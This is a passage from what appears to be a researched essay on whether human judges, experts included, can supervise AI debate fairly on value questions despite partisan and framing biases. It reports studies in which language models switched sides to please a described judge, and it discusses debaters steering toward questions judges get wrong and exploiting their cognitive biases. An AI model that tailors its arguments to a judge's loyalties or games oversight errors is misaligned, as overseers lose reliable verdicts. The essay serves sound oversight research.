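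In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues similarly list biased judgment and contested values as separate obstacles to human supervision of AI.

A party-swap experiment can detect Anna's kind of bias only if the swapped detail is irrelevant, and people may also disagree about whether it is. Someone who believes that abortion kills a child might think a university should be more willing to fund speakers who oppose abortion. Her answer would then change with the speaker even though she applied the same principle each time. To account for this, researchers could ask participants some weeks before the experiment whether a group's cause should affect its funding. Participants who said no but then changed their answers with the cause would be violating a principle they had endorsed.

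Giving the same answer when the parties are swapped does not prove that a person is impartial, either. A student whose side invites the most controversial speakers has a partisan reason to favour generous security funding for everyone, so he would give the same answer in both versions. Other value questions, such as whether abortion is wrong, have no parties to swap.

### Why expertise might or might not help

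Situation sense depends on prototypes that members of a profession share, but ethicists have rival ones. One ethicist may see the dispute over the speaker as a case about censorship, and another may see it as a case about dividing a budget. Value questions also don't meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition, because nothing that happens after the university decides will show whether it struck the right balance. The answer to a value question often has political meaning in itself, and that kind of meaning may be why doctors lost their impartiality when they read about ivermectin.

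On the other hand, avoiding this bias takes only consistency, which people can practise without knowing the right answer. A judge has to explain why she is treating a case differently from an earlier one, and the losing side's lawyers will look for discrepancies. Moral philosophers test a principle by changing the details of an imagined case and asking whether their verdict should change, which is close to running a party-swap experiment on themselves. Their colleagues can point out inconsistencies even if nobody can verify the verdicts.

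If such habits protect anyone, they should protect professional philosophers who are judging the kinds of case they teach.

### Philosophers and moral dilemmas

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral dilemmas and varied the order within each pair. One pair came from the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle is about to kill five people. In the switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, he can stop it only by pushing someone into its path.

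The order of the cases affected all the groups' judgments to a similar extent. People were more likely to judge the two trolley cases alike if they had considered the footbridge case first.

The order also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using a person's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman later called the evidence for this effect on principles tentative, because it appeared for some principles and not for others. If the effect is real, it undermines the hope that giving reasons will expose bias, because philosophers may choose their principles to rationalise verdicts that an irrelevant detail has already influenced.

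The two researchers then tried to give philosophers the best chance of doing better. For *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, including 104 professors who specialised in ethics, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated two trolley-style cases from "extremely morally good" to "extremely morally bad". They then chose between two responses to a disaster, which the researchers described in one of two ways.

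In one such problem, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. The table shows both descriptions.

| Description | Safe programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/4 chance that all 800 are saved, 3/4 chance that nobody is |
| Deaths | 600 people will die | 1/4 chance that nobody dies, 3/4 chance that all 800 do |

The two rows describe the same choice, and both programmes save 200 people on average. Yet people tend to prefer the safe programme when they read about lives saved and the risky one when they read about deaths.

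Half the participants also received instructions to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and they had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

Philosophers showed substantial order and framing effects, no smaller than those of the other academics. The instruction and the delay did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who already knew the problems, who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand, or who claimed expertise on the issues in question.

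Fifteen seconds is a short time, and the participants answered an online questionnaire with no colleagues to object. Schwitzgebel and Cushman therefore tested the habits of individual philosophers, not those of a profession that spends years publishing and criticising arguments.

They also tested order and framing, not identity. Neither "200 will be saved" nor "600 will die" favours anyone's group, so these errors, like anchoring in judges, may be a poor guide to identity-protective cognition. But the results do weaken the argument from habits of consistency. A philosopher who routinely asks whether a change of detail matters should notice that the two descriptions of the disease are equivalent, especially after being told to look for other descriptions.

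Another experiment came closer to a party swap. Tobia and two colleagues tested for actor–observer bias, the tendency to judge an act differently depending on whether oneself or someone else performs it. According to Schwitzgebel and Cushman's summary, philosophers were about as biased as other people, but in the opposite direction. Changing who acts is much like changing who benefits, but the experiment compared oneself with another person, not two rival groups.

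A lack of analytic skill does not explain these results. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did unusually well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, and Kahan's most partisan participants scored highest on the same test.

### How an AI debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers have since tried several versions, which mostly follow these steps:

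1. The researchers choose a question and two opposing answers.
2. They assign each answer to one of two AI debaters, usually copies of the same model.
3. The debaters argue for a fixed number of rounds, often three. In many versions both write at the same time, so that neither has the last word.
4. A judge reads the exchange, and in some versions asks questions.
5. The judge decides which debater is right. If the developer is using debate for training, this decision becomes the reward, and the debaters learn to produce arguments that judges accept.

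AI debate depends on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. A judge who could not have found an error herself may recognise it once the other debater points it out.

This advantage mostly disappears on a value question. A debater who argues that open debate matters more than equal shares is not lying, and his opponent cannot refute him. She can still expose false claims about the cost of the guards. She could also ask the judge whether he would decide the same way if the speaker were on the other side, which might make him more consistent. But a debater who knows the judge's politics can instead remind him which side the speaker is on.

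Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found some evidence that AI systems would adapt to the judge in this way. They collected moral dilemmas and contested questions, recorded which side each of four language models took, and kept the 145 on which the models' answers were stable. They then described to each model a judge who was likely to hold the opposite view and asked which side it would prefer to defend. In one example, they told a model that had put duty before retribution that its judge was a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. The models tended to choose the side the judge was likely to favour over the one they had taken before.

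The models were nevertheless more persuasive when they defended the side they had originally taken. This is a little reassuring, but the judge was another language model, instructed to be objective. Carro and colleagues did not test whether people with strong loyalties would reward a debater for appealing to those loyalties.

### Human judges of AI debates

The idea that debate needs research on its judges dates from soon after debate was proposed. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that human values are too complex to write down as simple rules, so developers will have to learn them by asking people questions. The quality of the answers then depends on the people who give them. The paper defines human values as whatever leads people to choose one option over another, corrected by reflection and allowing for differences between groups. Irving and Askell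 thought only experiments on people could resolve the uncertainties about human reasoning, emotion and bias.

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) screened 650 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, and chose judges by their prior beliefs about COVID-19, selecting 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. The judges decided whether specific claims about the disease were true, before and after an exchange with AI advisers. In a debate, two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In a consultancy, the comparison condition, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right about half the time. The table shows how often the judges were correct before and after each kind of exchange.

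| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream judges and sceptics by about 7 points. They report that debate helped mainstream judges most, because its advantage over consultancy was 15 points for mainstream judges and 5 for sceptics. But that difference arises because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate.

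This is encouraging, because we would expect judges who were protecting their group to use the debates to defend its position. However, the two groups were about equally accurate at the start, which suggests that few of the claims divided them, unless the truth favoured each side about equally often. One claim, for example, was that home-made cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks, which a person can accept without taking a side on masks in general. Rahman and colleagues also tested debate on climate claims, but only with language models as judges.

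A larger experiment produced similar results on less political subjects. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied 507 lay participants from Prolific. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about their topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference.

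Even after the debate, these judges did only modestly better than guessing. The beliefs they gave up were misconceptions rather than commitments, and people can change their minds about a topic like the history of supersonic flight without losing friends. The experiment therefore shows that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but it is weak evidence about beliefs that signal group membership.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that lay judges' verdicts shift toward the side whose arguments exploit common biases, whether or not that side is right.

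*Confirmation bias* (2025), by Recchia and colleagues, describes the ideal judge as someone with neutral prior beliefs who doesn't know which answer the untrusted AI system favours. *Confirmation bias* (2026), the version presented at a conference in January, also includes a reanalysis of earlier research that had seemed to show that simple oversight methods work. The human evaluators in that research probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that will shrink as models improve.

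The advice to find neutral judges makes sense for factual questions but not for value questions. A judge with no prior view about whether open debate matters more than equal shares has no basis for choosing between them. A developer can ask only that she be neutral about the parties.

The next table compares these experiments with the earlier ones on judges and philosophers.

| Experiment | Who judged | AI debate? | Value question? | Party swap? |
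|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | Judges, lawyers, students, public | No | No | Yes |
| Schwitzgebel and Cushman | Philosophers, other academics | No | Yes | No |
| Rahman and colleagues | Laypeople, language models | Yes | No | No |
| Carro and colleagues, 2025 | A language model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Laypeople, language models | Yes | No | No |

None of these teams asked professional judges or domain experts to decide an AI debate about a value question, and no other published study appears to have done so. Any claim about how such judges would behave is an extrapolation from experiments that each lack at least two of the relevant features.

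### Designing debates for fallible judges

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have looked for ways to make debate work even when its judges make systematic errors. Their research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, builds on Irving and Askell's ideas and includes several questions about choosing and organising judges. Two examples are whether developers should give less weight to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, and whether it helps judges to discuss a question first or have more time to think.

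The agenda assumes that someone could in theory know the quality of an AI system's output, even if the judges cannot. That assumption excludes value questions, unless there are moral facts that someone could in principle discover.

A 2025 post by the institute, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, sets out a more formal approach. In theoretical versions of debate, the debaters break a difficult question into many small ones, and a person answers some of these. The post's proposal rests on an assumption about how often that person is wrong:

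P(the human answer to *x* is wrong) ≤ ε, for questions *x* drawn from a distribution μ

Here ε might be 5%, and μ is the mix of questions used to measure the error rate. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to defeat her. Bob may overrule the human answers on up to a fraction ε of questions. Alice can then win only if she has an argument that holds up despite that many wrong answers, no matter which ones they are, so nobody needs to identify them.

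The post identifies a weakness in this idea. People may be right about 95% of the questions they normally face, but trained debaters could steer a debate toward the other 5%.

Politicised subjects make this problem worse, because group loyalty concentrates errors in a few areas. Since questions about abortion are a tiny fraction of all the questions people answer, Bob could overrule every answer relevant to an abortion debate without reaching his limit, and Alice would have no way to win. A reader of the post raises the same difficulty with an example from computer science.

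When there are no known right answers to compare with, one way to measure ε is to see whether people change their answers when they have more time and more help from experts. This check works best on factual questions. On value questions, more time and help might only give a partisan judge better arguments.

The problem goes beyond politics. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much AI safety research consists of tasks with no clear criteria for success, and that human judgment of these tasks is systematically flawed.

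A party-swap experiment can measure part of ε even when no one knows the right answers. Suppose judges agree that a group's cause should not matter, but their identity impact on such questions is 10 points. Then at least 10 judges in 100 would answer differently if the parties changed places. Each of those judges breaks her own principle in at least one of the two versions, so at least 10 of the 200 answers are wrong by the judges' own standards, and the true error rate is at least 5%.

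### Auditing a pool of judges

Consider a developer who has recruited judges for AI debates, half of them egalitarian individualists and half hierarchical communitarians. To find out whether loyalty affects their decisions, the developer could use the dispute over the invited speaker:

1. Some weeks beforehand, ask the judges whether a student group's cause should affect its funding, and include only those who say it shouldn't.
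2. Prepare one debate about whether the university should pay for the guards. Make two versions that differ only in whether the group supports or opposes abortion rights.
3. Give each judge one version at random, so that the four combinations of outlook and version have equal numbers.
4. Record each decision before the judges talk to one another.
5. Calculate the identity impact.

Suppose that 784 judges take part, 196 in each combination, and that these percentages vote to pay:

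| Outlook | Group supports abortion rights | Group opposes abortion | Shift toward own side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian individualist | 57% | 45% | +12 |
| Hierarchical communitarian | 46% | 54% | +8 |

The identity impact is (12 + 8) ÷ 2 = 10 points.

The next step is to work out how much this estimate might be off by chance. If *N* judges take part, each of the four percentages comes from *N*/4 people. When answers are near 50–50, the variance of each percentage, written as a proportion, is:

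(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (*N*/4) = 1/*N*

The identity impact is half the result of adding and subtracting four such proportions, so its variance is a quarter of 4/*N*, or 1/*N*, and its standard error is 1/√*N*. For 784 judges, the standard error is 1/28, or 3.6 points, and the 95% margin of error is about 7 points. The developer would know that the judges were biased, but the true impact could be anywhere from 3 to 17 points.

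To have an 80% chance of detecting an impact at the usual 5% significance level, the impact must be about 2.8 standard errors. If *d* is the impact as a proportion, then:

*N* = (2.8 ÷ *d*)²

By this calculation, a developer needs about 780 judgments to detect a 10-point impact and about 3,100 to detect a 5-point one. Halving the size of the bias quadruples the number of judgments needed to detect it.

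These numbers are large for experts. The 2016 experiment had only 253 judges.

A developer could ask each expert to decide several disputes, say eight, showing them only one version of each. But one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so eight answers from one expert contain less information than eight answers from different people. If the correlation between one expert's answers were 0.1, the standard adjustment would multiply the required number of judgments by 1 + (7 × 0.1) = 1.7. The developer would then need about 1,330 judgments from about 170 experts. Using several disputes would also show whether the bias was limited to one of them, although experts who saw many political disputes might guess the study's purpose.

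Testing whether debate reduces the bias would take more judges. The developer would have to compare judges who read a debate with judges who read only a neutral summary, and the estimate of bias in each group has its own margin of error. Detecting a 10-point difference between the two estimates would take about 1,570 judgments in each condition, or about 3,100 in all. Comparing experts with laypeople would take the same number.

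A result near zero would not rule out bias. With 784 judgments, an estimate of exactly zero would leave a range of about −7 to 7 points, so there could still be a 5-point bias. The audit also covers only the loyalties that the developer thought to swap.

### Mixed panels

A developer who cannot find judges without loyalties could instead combine judges whose loyalties conflict. Suppose a panel decides by majority, and each judge has a 55% chance of voting for a result when it favours her own side and a 45% chance when it favours the other side. The table shows how much more likely, in percentage points, a panel is to reach a result when it favours the panel's larger group than when it favours the other side.

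| Panel | Identity impact |
|---|---|
| One judge | 10 points |
| Three judges with the same outlook | 15 points |
| Seven judges with the same outlook | 22 points |
| Two judges with one outlook and one with the other | 5 points |

Adding judges who share an outlook makes the bias worse, because a majority vote amplifies any tendency the judges have in common. Mixing judges with different outlooks reduces it. If the developer draws each panel at random from an evenly divided pool, the bias averages out to zero across cases, although in any one case it still depends on who is on the panel.

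How the judges interact may matter as much as who they are. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, human judges were most accurate when they voted independently and confident judges' votes counted for more. This method raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

The experiments on diversity used only panels of language models. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in seven-judge panels drawn from five different models, but did not help panels made up of copies of one model. In panels of three copies, a model in the minority was about three times as likely as one in the majority to change its answer during discussion, and about ten times as likely when the panel had to reach a consensus. If people behave similarly, an expert with an unusual outlook might add little to a panel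 that talks before it votes.

Experts with an unusual outlook may also be hard to find. Only 9 of the 71 research teams that Borjas and Breznau studied favoured tougher immigration laws. A developer who wanted balanced panels of immigration researchers might have to use the same few people repeatedly or recruit less qualified ones.

On a value question, a mixed panel can also reveal that reasonable people disagree, which a uniform panel cannot. If a panel splits almost evenly over the speaker, a developer who trains an AI system only on the majority's answer discards that information. The system might learn to treat one side's values as correct when it was nearly a matter of chance which side won.

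### Separating facts from values

Another approach is to separate the factual questions from the value question. A debate with evidence can help to settle how much the guards would cost and how many other events the university would have to cancel. How many cancellations are acceptable in order to hear one speaker would remain a value question.

Dividing the question lets experts answer the parts they trained for and lets people judge the value part without knowing which group invited the speaker. Hiding the parties' identities is simpler than finding judges who can ignore them. It also resembles the conditions under which judges did well in 2016, since the political meaning lies in the parties rather than the answer.

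But Irving and Askell doubted that people building AI systems can cleanly separate facts from values. The number of cancelled events matters only to someone who already thinks that fairness between groups is at stake, so whoever lists the relevant facts has made part of the value judgment. The wording matters too. "The university can hear this speaker if it cancels six events" and "the university can save six events if it turns this speaker away" describe the same choice, but the philosophers' answers to the disease problem suggest that expert judges would respond to them differently.

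Like the doctors who read about ivermectin, experts might let their politics affect even the factual part of the question, such as how likely violence is at an anti-abortion speech. A developer could hide the speech's cause from them too, but they may need to know it, because some causes attract more violent protests than others.

A developer also cannot hide what a question is about when the answer itself is political. Judges of a debate on whether the law should permit abortion will know which answer their side prefers, no matter how the developer splits up the question.
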